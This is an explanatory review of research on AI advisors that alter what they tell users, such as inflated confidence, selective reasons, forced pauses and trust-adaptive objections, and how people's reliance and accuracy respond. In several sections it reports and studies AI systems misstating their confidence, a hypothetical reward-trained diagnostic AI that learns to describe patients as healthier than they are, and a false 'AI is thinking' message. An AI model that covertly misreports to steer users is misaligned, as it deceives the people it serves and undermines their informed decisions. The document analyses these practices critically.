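# How people respond when an AI system adjusts what it tells them for their own good

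## What does it mean for an AI system to adjust what it tells people for their own good?

AI systems now advise people on medical diagnoses, loan applications and plans that depend on the weather, and in most of these settings a person still makes the final decision. Designers can let such a system report its results unchanged, or they can build it to alter the message because they think the unaltered one would lead many users to decide badly. An adjustment is any change a system makes to the content, selection, timing or source of what it tells a person in order to improve that person's decision or protect them.

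An AI assistant might help people judge which of two artistic periods a painting belongs to. For one painting, its answer has a 60% chance of being right. Its users tend to ignore advice given at 60%, even on hard paintings where their own answers are little better than chance, so the designers have it display 80% instead, without changing the period it recommends. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a change of this kind and found that it could raise users' accuracy. Before the change, people revised their answers only about half the time after seeing advice. A statistical model the researchers fitted to this behaviour implied that advice has little effect on people until its stated confidence passes a certain level.

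### Why accurate information can lead to a worse decision

To anyone who reads probabilities correctly, an honest 60% is worth more than an inflated 80%. Many people don't read them correctly. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose under risk, holds that small probabilities count for more than they should in people's choices and large ones for less. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, use the theory's standard formula for the weight w that a person gives to a stated probability p:

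w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

A smaller γ means a stronger distortion. At γ = 0.71, which earlier researchers fitted to people in the United States, a stated 90% carries the weight of about 79%, and a stated 5% the weight of about 11%. Nizri and colleagues therefore invert the formula. If the true figure is 80%, the system displays roughly 90% so that the user acts as if it were 80%. This reasoning has a weakness, because Kahneman and Tversky meant their weights to describe choices, and a person can give a probability too little weight in a choice while fully believing it.

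People also misjudge how much to rely on their own estimates. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets in which 17,296 people made a numerical estimate, saw someone else's, and could then revise their own. They moved 32% of the way towards the other estimate when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. The average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than either alone, so moving about halfway is a fair benchmark, and most people move less than that.

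*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people underuse advice because they don't know how good the adviser is. Across two experiments, 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots alongside seven artificial advisers of differing skill. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants about their own record and each adviser's characteristics. People still gave too much weight to their own judgement, and they lost the most potential benefit when the adviser was good. This is among the best evidence that accurate information alone can fail. Altering the information may not be the right remedy, though, since training people to use advice might also work.

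Confidence makes the problem worse. In an exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. This does harm when the confidence is misplaced. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to discount AI advice they should have taken. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which longer explanations made users more confident in an AI's answers but no better at spotting wrong ones.

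People can lose a lot by overriding good advice. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and mistaken advice in only 9.7%. Part of that gap exists because a system that is usually right gives people more correct advice to override. Still, a designer who sees such figures will be tempted to make the system more persuasive.

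Warnings raise a different problem because people tire of them. Hospital software alerts clinicians to possible drug allergies and other dangers, but the alerts are often false, and clinicians get into the habit of dismissing them. Override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026). *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review, describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses reported on themselves at a single point in time, so the study can't establish that the alerts caused the loss. If they did, each extra warning, even an accurate one, makes people less likely to pay attention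 to the next.

An AI system can learn to adjust what it tells people without anyone planning it. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, imagine a diagnostic AI that learns from whether it and a doctor together reach the right diagnosis. The doctor enjoys interesting surgery and so tends to judge patients to be sicker than they are. Accurate output would work best for an unbiased doctor, but with this one it leads to too many wrong diagnoses, and milder output earns a higher reward. A system that maximises reward will therefore describe patients as healthier than they are, because it has learned that the doctor will adjust upwards. The argument is mathematical and is not backed by an experiment. It requires a reward that depends on the joint result and a bias steady enough to learn, and many real settings could meet both conditions.

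### The kinds of adjustment

Adjustments differ in which part of the message they touch:

- Changing a number. The painting assistant displays 80% when its answer has a 60% chance of being right.
- Choosing or altering the reasons. A diagnostic assistant shows a doctor who seems too trusting some reasons why its own recommendation may be wrong.
- Filtering what people see. Hospital software learns which alerts a prescriber always dismisses and stops displaying them, at the risk of automation complacency (checking a usually reliable system less than its error rate warrants).
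- Delaying or withholding an answer. The assistant makes the user wait before going on, so that the user has time to think.
- Switching which model replies. ChatGPT has passed some emotionally sensitive messages to a different model from the one the user picked.

The pause and the reasons against the system's own advice both come from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), in which an assistant changed its behaviour according to how much the user trusted it. A real product can combine several kinds of adjustment. For example, a filter that holds back an alert until the end of a shift changes both selection and timing.

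Designers were adjusting what systems told people for their own good long before chatbots. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) gave the name "benevolent deception" to deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer, and argued that researchers had focused entirely on eliminating malicious deception and ignored the rest. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* recounts one of the oldest cases, a 1960s telephone exchange that connected callers to a wrong number when it failed to put their call through. Callers assumed that they had misdialled and tried again. Vice's *if my smartphone was really that smart it would lie to me* describes another of Adar's cases, arm rehabilitation equipment that misleads patients so that they try harder.

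An AI system that adjusts what it tells people for their own good aims to help them make a better decision, whether or not they like the message. A sycophantic system instead tells people what pleases them. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) describes sycophancy as the tendency of language models to mirror the user at the expense of the facts.

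### Disclosure, truth and whose good it is

An undisclosed adjustment is one the person has not been told about. Disclosure can range from a line in the terms of service to a label beside the altered figure. An adjustment can be visible but undisclosed, as when a user notices a forced pause but takes it for a slow connection. Swaminathan and Danks acknowledge that asking for consent could undo the benefit, which gives designers a practical reason not to disclose. Telling people may also reduce trust. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025), a study of the external displays vehicles use to signal to other road users, participants who knew that deception was possible trusted the display less, whether or not any deception took place.

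Systems also differ in whether they select among true statements or state something false. An alert filter displays only genuine alerts, while the painting assistant displays a false number. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead the user, and they do not propose it for practical use. The altered number can be defended only for a user who distorts probabilities to the average degree, because running the weighting formula backwards is meant to leave that user acting on something closer to the truth. Someone who reads probabilities well, or who multiplies the displayed figure by the loss from a mistake, ends up worse off than with the honest number.

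Selecting what to tell someone can be deceptive even if every statement is true. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines deception as getting a person to choose what someone else prefers for them, instead of what they prefer themselves, by shaping the information available to them.

That definition depends on who judges what is good for the user. The judge might be the user, whose stated goal the system serves, or the designer, who believes they know better. Sometimes the adjustment benefits someone else. In the surgery example, it protects the patient and works against what the doctor wants, so Swaminathan and Danks point out that the usual arguments about paternalism (overriding someone's wishes for their own benefit) don't apply. They propose conditions that would together be enough to make even an undisclosed adjustment permissible. There must be good evidence that the user's own values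 are doing harm, and reason to believe that those harmed would reasonably consent to the adjustment if they knew of it in advance. The adjustment's goal must be achievable and must matter morally much more than the user's. The adjustment must go no further than is necessary to achieve that goal, and the system must work to limit side effects. The consent condition matters most and is the hardest to check, because nobody asks for the consent.

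Adjusting what a system tells people can also serve the developer's interests. By sparing callers an error message, the telephone exchange also protected the telephone company from blame. Narwane and colleagues see the same problem in chatbots, where the friendly manner and ready-made suggestions that help users can also be used to mislead them.

### How researchers measure the effects

Most of the evidence comes from the judge-advisor system, an experimental design in which the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people use AI advice, and in 20 of them participants decided before seeing the advice. Without that initial answer, nobody can tell whether a person followed the advice or would have given the same answer anyway.

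In Srinivasan and Thomason's version, each participant works through 30 problems, which are science questions for laypeople and diagnoses for doctors. After giving a final answer, the participant learns the correct one and rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. For numerical estimates, researchers usually compute the weight of advice, which is (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate). Someone who first guesses 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 430 km has a weight of advice of 0.3.

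*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of the difference between trust and reliance. Trust is a person's belief that the system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. It is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system says. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, since an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. When Nizri and colleagues adjusted displayed probabilities to correct for the weighting described above, people's decisions tracked the predictions more closely but their ratings of trust did not change, so measuring trust alone would have missed the effect.

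Over-reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Some papers call these misuse and disuse. Lee and See's examples of over-reliance include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their examples of under-reliance include paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers.

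Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason built a calibrated assistant by drawing a confidence level at random between 50% and 95%, then making the advice correct with that probability. Decision quality is how good the person's final decisions are, usually measured by their accuracy against a known answer. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 of the 22 studies used it, more than any other measure.

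An invented example shows how the measures fit together. A person answers 100 two-option questions and disagrees with the system on 50 of them.

| | Person keeps own answer | Person switches to the system's answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System is right | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| System is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The system's advice is wrong in 20 of the 50 disagreements, and the person accepts it in 8 of those, so over-reliance is 8/20, or 40%. The advice is right in the other 30, and the person rejects it in 12, so under-reliance is 12/30, or 40%. The person ends up with 30 correct answers, the same number as if they had accepted all the advice. Accepting all the right advice and rejecting all the wrong advice would have given 50.

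Now suppose an adjustment makes the person 20 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, good or bad. Over-reliance rises to 60% and under-reliance falls to 20%. The person gains six correct answers where the system was right and loses four where it was wrong, for a total of 32. Decision quality has improved, although the person is no better at recognising the system's mistakes and now accepts more of them. If the system had been wrong in most of the disagreements, the same adjustment would have lowered the total.

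The figures also depend on what researchers count. Srinivasan and Thomason count only disagreements. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, agreeing with the system on a wrong answer is over-reliance too. If the person and the system were both wrong on 10 of the other 50 questions and both right on the remaining 40, over-reliance in the example becomes 60% (18/30) and under-reliance about 17% (12/70). Two studies can therefore report very different rates for the same behavior, and comparing them requires checking the denominators.

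These experiments are also short, and they mostly study people with no special stake in the task. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, and seven simulated the AI. Participants in Nizri and colleagues' rain experiment saw 20 forecasts and took 19.5 minutes on average. A session that short can detect a change in reliance or decision quality, but it can't show how a year of adjusted advice affects unaided performance (how well a person does the task without the system), or whether earlier use has reduced it, which researchers call deskilling.

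## Can overstating the AI's confidence lead to better decisions?

In the main experiment on this question, overstating the AI's confidence made people more accurate, but the AI was also much more accurate than the people it advised. To choose how much to overstate, Vodrahalli and colleagues built a statistical model of how people use advice, then searched for the display that the model predicted would make people's final answers most accurate.

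### How the method chooses what to display

To build the model, the researchers recruited between 49 and 79 US residents for each of four tasks: identifying a painting's period, recognizing the American city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit posts, and judging from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants placed a pointer on a scale that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. They then saw the advice as a marker on the same scale and could move their pointer. The researchers told them the advice was about 80% accurate, but never told them whether any particular answer was right.

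The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people who had worked without help. This made the advice roughly calibrated, with higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones.

The share of answers that people changed ranged from 35% on the sarcasm task to 56% on the cities task. Because so many answers stayed the same, the model of the user has two stages. The first estimates the probability that the person changes their answer, and the second estimates how much they change it if they do. Each stage is a small neural network that takes in the person's first answer, the advice, whether the two agree, and details such as age and education.

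The display is a function of A, the log-odds that the AI gives to one of the two answers. If the AI gives that answer a probability p, then A = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is positive when the AI favours the answer and negative when it favours the other one. The displayed probability is

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A)(α|A| + β)))

α controls how steeply the displayed confidence rises with the real one, and β sets a minimum. The sign(A) term keeps the recommended answer the same. With α = 1 and β = 0, the function returns the unadjusted probability.

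Take α = 1 and β = 1, which are illustrative values and not the ones the researchers fitted. If the AI gives a 60% chance that a painting is Baroque, A is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. Adding β gives 1.405, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.405)) is 0.803, so the user sees about 80%. If the AI gives Baroque only 40%, A is −0.405 and the user sees about 20%, which still favours the other period. These settings multiply the odds of the recommended answer by about 2.7, and the change is largest when the AI is least sure:

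| AI's true confidence | Displayed confidence |
|---|---|
| 51% | 74% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 75% | 89% |
| 90% | 96% |

To fit α and β, the researchers passed their data through the function and then through the model of the user. They adjusted the two values until the model's predicted final answers came as close as possible to the truth. Everyone got the same function, whatever their age or first answer. The fitted β was large, so even the weakest advice was shown with a confidence well above 50%.

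### What happened when people saw the altered figures

The researchers then recruited 50 new US residents for each task and randomly assigned each person to the honest or the altered display. People in the earlier data were right on 64% to 73% of questions before seeing advice, while the AI was right on 78% to 90%. The altered display increased accuracy on nearly all the tasks, and the gains were larger on art and cities, where the AI was most accurate.

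A UK replication tested the function fitted to the US data on the art and cities tasks, with 50 new participants for each. With the altered display, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on art, 1.7 points higher on cities and 5.2 points higher overall. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries (p = 0.009).

The replication is good evidence that the effect wasn't limited to one group of participants. It is weaker evidence that the method works in general, because the researchers repeated only the two tasks on which the AI had the biggest advantage. The figure for any single task is also imprecise, because the 50 participants were split between two displays.

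In a follow-up on the art task, Vodrahalli and colleagues added two displays that gave every piece of advice the same confidence, one moderate and one close to certainty. Adjusted for differences in people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19 points with the honest display, 28.5 with the fitted function, 26.5 with the constant moderate display and 29.1 with the constant near-certain one. The constant displays gave people no way to tell strong advice from weak, yet they worked about as well as the fitted function. People seem to have gained mostly by accepting the AI's answers more often, rather than by learning which ones to accept.

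People could have gained more by accepting all of the AI's answers. In the follow-up, those who saw the fitted function got 82.7% of their final answers right, while the AI was right on about 90% of the paintings.

### When pushing people towards the AI pays

The earlier example of 100 two-option questions follows a general rule. If an altered display makes people more likely to switch to the AI's answer whenever they disagree with it, and the increase, d, is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, the overall change in accuracy is

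change = d × (a − h)

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy without it. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the push helps on average. If it is less accurate, the push does harm. The table applies the formula to the accuracies that Vodrahalli and colleagues report, for a display that makes people 20 percentage points more likely to switch.

| Task | People alone | AI | Predicted gain from the push |
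|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 90.1% | 5.3 points |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 3.4 points |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | 1.6 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 1.1 points |

If the AI on the sarcasm task had been only 60% accurate, the same overstatement of confidence would have lowered people's scores by about 2.5 points. In the researchers' own simulations, the predicted gain also rose with the AI's accuracy, from 0.7 points at 75% to 1.9 points at 79% and 3.1 points at 85%. In a separate experiment, overstated confidence reduced the benefit people got from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

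Many people rely too little on an AI that is more accurate than they are. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered 37% of questions correctly on their own and 50% after seeing the answers of an AI they knew was about 76% accurate. They improved by only about a third as much as they would have by always accepting the AI's answer, so a push towards the AI would probably have helped them.

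The formula also raises an objection to overstating confidence at all. The gain keeps growing until people accept everything the AI recommends, so if accuracy is all that matters, a good case for overstating confidence is a better case for letting the AI decide. The usual reasons to keep a person involved are that they can catch some of the AI's mistakes or that somebody has to take responsibility for the decision. Overstated confidence weakens both reasons, because it discourages people from overruling the AI when it is wrong and leads them to take responsibility for decisions based on a false number.

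Even when an AI is more accurate than people on average, people can do better on some questions. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each statement was true and could look things up online. When that probability was 50%, making GPT-4o's answer no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. They were more accurate than GPT-4o when its confidence in its answer was below about two-thirds, and less accurate above that.

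The function g would have suited the fact-checking task badly, because it inflates weak advice the most, and the fact-checkers were more accurate than the AI when its advice was weak. On the hard paintings, people's own answers were little better than chance, so they had less to lose by following a 60% recommendation. A designer therefore needs to know that the AI is more accurate than people on the questions where the display will change their minds.

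Agarwal and colleagues found a better policy for fact-checking that didn't misstate the AI's confidence. The AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing its true probability. They predicted 75.1% accuracy for this policy, compared with 73.5% when people decided every statement with the AI's help. When they tested five policies on new participants, each result was within 1.6 points of the prediction. None of the five overstated the AI's confidence, so the experiment can't rule out that overstating it would help where the AI was confident but people still resisted it.

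The same study's estimates suggest that participants gave the AI about the right weight but gave their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Overstating the AI's confidence could offset this overconfidence, but it would mislead anyone who judged their own knowledge well.

Evidence on experts is less encouraging. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested only members of the public, and list the lack of expert tasks as a limitation. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave AI predictions to professional radiologists and found no improvement in their average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which a more confident display would counter. But they also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both partly reflect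 the same information. A more confident display could make this second mistake worse, because a doctor who already agreed with the AI would become even more certain.

According to Vodrahalli and colleagues, overstating an AI's confidence helps in some cases but not all. They work through an idealised case in which a person follows the AI's advice only if its confidence exceeds their own by at least 10 percentage points. If that person is 65% sure and the AI is 70% sure of the opposite answer, the best figure to display is just over 75%, the minimum needed to change the person's mind. When the AI's confidence is close to 50%, it is best to display it unchanged. For a person who misjudges their own accuracy in certain ways, the best figure can be lower than the AI's actual confidence.

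A system that made these corrections would need an accurate model of each user. The researchers had only a model of the average user, which fits their warning against using the method in practice.

### Language models often overstate their confidence already

The case for overstatement assumes a roughly calibrated AI and a user who relies on it too little. Neither assumption is safe with language models. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed pieces in a collaborative puzzle and was right 53% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned to its choices averaged 97%. To improve people's decisions with that system, a designer would need to lower that figure. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people don't make this correction themselves.

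People can also rely heavily on a language model from the start. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), reliance on the model's advice was 83% on the first trial. When participants learned the correct answers, they adjusted their reliance to match how reliable the model was. In the final trials without such feedback, models changed participants' minds 89% of the time when they had started with low confidence and 44% when they had started with high confidence. Overstating the model's confidence would have corrected little under-reliance among the unsure participants, since they already followed its advice so often.

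Advice can make people too certain even when it is bad. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could consult AI advice that was usually wrong. These people almost stopped answering "I don't know", and their average confidence was about 76, compared with 30 for people without the AI. Paying them for accuracy restored some of their caution, but far from all of it. Most of the judge-advisor experiments in which people gave advice too little weight asked them to commit to an answer first. People who ask a chatbot a question often have no answer of their own to defend, so results from one setting may not carry over to the other.

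### What users learn from the figures

Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that users would keep responding to the display in the same way, but acknowledged that real users may adapt. Their participants had little chance to adapt because they never learned which answers were right.

In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants saw an AI's judgement about which colour of dots was most common in an animation, along with its confidence, and had to say whether the AI was right. The numbers of dots were equal, so the only useful clue was how the AI's confidence related to its record. Participants got feedback after every trial. With an overconfident AI, they judged correctly 55% of the time in the first 10 of 50 trials and 87% in the last 10. They accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. They did about equally well with an underconfident AI and one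 that was neither overconfident nor underconfident.

If people can learn to discount an overconfident AI in 50 trials, a designer who shows 80% confidence when the true figure is 60% may get only a short-lived benefit. Once users learn that "80%" means 60%, any tendency to ignore advice at that level may return. They may also stop believing the AI's stated confidence when it is accurate, and trust can be slow to recover after confident mistakes.

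The experiment made learning unusually easy, though. Feedback was immediate, and the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so clearly that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. A doctor may not learn whether a diagnosis was right for months, if ever. Overstatement would last longest in settings like that, where its mistakes would also be hardest to detect.

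The confidence an AI displays can also change how certain people are when they later work alone. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first practised with the correct answers, then with an AI that was about 94% accurate, and finally took a test without either. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw probabilities that had been recalibrated, which made them more extreme, and a third saw only the AI's answers.

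Only the group that saw the understated figures became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 (0 is perfect), while the other groups' errors barely changed. All three groups became 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate, so the understated figures didn't give people an advantage in telling the cells apart. The figures mainly made people less confident overall, which improved their calibration because they were novices who had started out far too confident.

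The display that helps most with the current decision may therefore be the wrong one for someone who will later decide alone. The experiment compared understated figures with honest ones and had no overstated display, so it gives no direct evidence that overstatement harms people's calibration. It also tested people in the same session, which took about an hour on average. The paper rejects secretly misreporting an AI's confidence, even for teaching. It argues that the calibrated probability should remain available and that any altered version should be labelled as altered.

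### Reshaping confidence while keeping it truthful

A display can be adjusted to the user without being false. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) observe that even perfectly calibrated confidence can lead a sensible person to the wrong decision. A calibrated 60% is correct on average, but it may be wrong for the cases where the user has a particular opinion, because the user may know things that the AI doesn't.

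An invented example shows the problem. A doctor should prescribe a risky treatment only if it has at least a 90% chance of helping. The doctor is doubtful about half the patients at each figure the AI displays and confident about the other half. The table shows how often the treatment would actually help.

| | AI displays 60% | AI displays 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 25% | 75% |
| Doctor is confident | 95% | 85% |
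| Average | 60% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since the averages match what it displays. But the doctor should treat only the patients about whom the doctor is confident and the AI displays 60%. Any sensible doctor will assume that a higher figure is a stronger reason to treat, and so won't treat these patients while refusing similar ones at 80%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many such situations, in which no rule that gives more trust to higher confidence is the best.

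They call the missing property human alignment. The AI's confidence is aligned if the true chance of the outcome never falls when the AI's confidence and the person's own confidence both rise or stay the same. With perfect alignment, at least one optimal decision rule trusts higher confidence figures more, and the loss from using such a rule stays small when violations of alignment are small.

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which means making the AI's confidence correct within each group of cases as well as on average. Here, each group contains the cases in which the user has the same level of confidence. The system first asks how confident the doctor is, then displays the figure that is accurate for patients about whom the doctor has that level of confidence. In the example, it would display 25% or 75% to a doubtful doctor and 95% or 85% to a confident one. The doctor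 could then treat every patient with a figure of at least 90%. Two doctors might see different figures for the same patient, but each figure would be accurate given that doctor's confidence.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed data from the art, cities, sarcasm and census tasks and found the fewest violations of alignment on cities. Cities was also the only task on which people's confidence after advice distinguished the two possible outcomes better than the AI's confidence did. Because the four tasks differ in many other ways, comparing them can't establish that alignment was the reason, and the researchers advised treating the conclusion with caution until someone had tested it on a single task.

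*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile. They saw 21 of the pile's 65 cards and made a guess, then saw a calibrated AI's confidence and could change their minds. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When people's first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best choice than those in the least-aligned group.

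That difference overstates what a designer could achieve, because the researchers changed the information people started with. In a more realistic comparison, they left the cards alone and used multicalibration to correct the AI's confidence in the least-aligned group. This increased people's chance of making the best choice by about 2 points. There was strong evidence of an improvement when people's first guess had been right, but only weak evidence when it had been wrong. The correction removed less than half of the worst misalignment, so a better one might achieve more.

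Alignment may also make an AI easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how much a learner loses through bad decisions before finding the best rule, with and without alignment. Without it, a user with three levels of confidence and an AI with eight may have to learn the right decision for each of 24 combinations. With perfect alignment, the user needs to learn only three cut-offs in the AI's confidence, one for each level of their own. In the general case, the unavoidable loss over T decisions grows at least as fast as √(|H| × |B| × T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. With perfect alignment, the paper's algorithm keeps the loss to the order of √(|H| × T × log T), however many levels the AI has. The advantage persisted in data from two earlier studies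 in which alignment was imperfect, but the learners were algorithms, and people may learn differently.

Human-aligned calibration avoids the main ethical objection to overstatement, and a user who works out what the system is doing has no reason to discount its figures. But the system must ask for the user's opinion before every answer, and it needs enough past cases to establish what each level of confidence means. It also can't help a user who gives accurate figures too little weight. If the true figure for a hard painting is still 60% after the system has taken the user's opinion into account, the system displays 60%, and a user who ignores advice at that level will ignore it.

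## What happens when the AI adapts to how much the user trusts it?

People who trust an AI too little reject some of its good advice, and people who trust it too much accept some of its bad advice. Overstating the AI's confidence makes both groups rely on it more, which only the first group needs. A trust-adaptive assistant instead adjusts what it says to the user's current level of trust. When trust is very low, it gives the user reasons to take its advice seriously. When trust is very high, it gives reasons for doubt or slows the user down.

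Srinivasan and Thomason tested this idea with an AI that was about as accurate as its users. On their own, laypeople got 67% of the science questions right and doctors got 74% of the diagnoses right, while the calibrated assistant was right 71% of the time. By the formula in the previous section, making people 20 percentage points more likely to switch to the assistant's answer would raise the laypeople's accuracy by 0.8 points and lower the doctors' by 0.6. Getting people to rely on the AI more in general would therefore barely change their accuracy. To improve much, they had to get better at telling its good advice from its bad advice.

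### How trust relates to the advice people accept

The science questions came from school exams and had two possible answers. The doctors read a short list of symptoms for each of 30 synthetic patients and chose between four diagnoses. Participants rated their trust after every problem, so Srinivasan and Thomason could compare each rating with what the person did on the next problem.

When doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

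The figures alone don't show that trust caused the difference. Doctors who find the cases difficult may both trust the AI more and have less basis for rejecting its mistakes. The later experiments are better evidence because they compared people who had an adaptive assistant with people who didn't.

### Giving reasons for and against the advice

Srinivasan and Thomason counted trust as low when the rating was below 5 out of 10 and as high when it was above 8. They tested four ways of responding:

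- When trust was low, the assistant added an argument for its recommendation.
- When trust was high, it added an argument that its recommendation might be wrong.
- When trust was high, it displayed its recommendation and made the user wait 10 seconds before giving a final answer.
- When trust was low, it displayed an "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds before giving its recommendation, although it was doing no extra thinking.

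OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the arguments. It had to argue for whatever the simulated assistant recommended, even when the recommendation was wrong. Arguments against a recommendation had to make clear that the assistant still recommended it. One question was which property of water makes it good at dissolving salts. The assistant correctly chose strong polarity, and the argument against it was that low pH might help some salts dissolve. A reader could reasonably take such a weak objection as a sign that the recommendation was right.

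Arguments for the AI's recommendation reduced under-reliance and improved accuracy, particularly when trust was low. When trust was high, arguments against the recommendation reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and the assistant, and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. An assistant that used both kinds of argument did better than one that used either alone. The largest reduction in inappropriate reliance (over-reliance and under-reliance combined) in any of the experiments was 38%.

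Srinivasan and Thomason don't say whether these percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Among the trusting doctors, over-reliance started at 26%, so a relative reduction of 20% would bring it to about 21%, while a reduction of 20 points would bring it to 6%. The paper does give the raw rates for one experiment, in which a real language model, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, helped people with the science questions. Each version of the assistant had 30 users.

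| Measure | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% | −20.7 | −32% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% | −14.0 | −25% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% | +9.4 | +16% |

The effect on a whole session is smaller than the table suggests, because the accuracy figures leave out problems on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The simulated assistant was right 71% of the time and its mistakes were random, so someone who is right 67% of the time would disagree with it on about 43% of two-option questions. A 10-point gain on those questions adds about 4 points to overall accuracy, and less if the person's trust is only sometimes very low or very high.

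The real model's objections also gave users information that the simulated assistant's did not. LLaMA answered each question 10 times, and the assistant recommended the most common answer. It could argue against that answer only if at least one of the 10 attempts had produced the other answer. Users were therefore more likely to see an objection when the model's answers were inconsistent, which is when users had most reason to doubt the recommendation.

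The forced pause also helped when trust was high. It is an example of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept an answer. The "AI is thinking" message took just as long but made little difference to reliance or accuracy, perhaps because people saw it before they had a recommendation to evaluate, whereas they could look at the recommendation during the forced pause. The message was also the only one of the four responses that required a false statement about what the assistant was doing. Srinivasan and Thomason tested the two delays only on science questions with the calibrated assistant, so the result may not apply to doctors.

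### Why adapting worked better than always explaining

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a simpler assistant that argued against its own advice every time. When users' trust was high, it helped them less than an assistant that raised objections only at those moments. With an overconfident assistant, constant objections left trusting users worse off than no objections. The researchers suggest that people stop examining objections they see every time, much as clinicians stop reading alerts that appear too often.

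Another possible explanation is that constant objections lower trust, so the people who still rated it above 8 after seeing them were unusually trusting. Comparing them with another assistant's high-trust users would then make constant objections look worse than they are. The same problem could affect the other results for low and high trust, since each kind of assistant can change who ends up in those groups. Reassuringly, objections timed to high trust improved the results in almost all settings when the researchers counted every disagreement, whatever the user's trust. Those improvements were smaller, as expected if the assistant changes its behaviour only some of the time.

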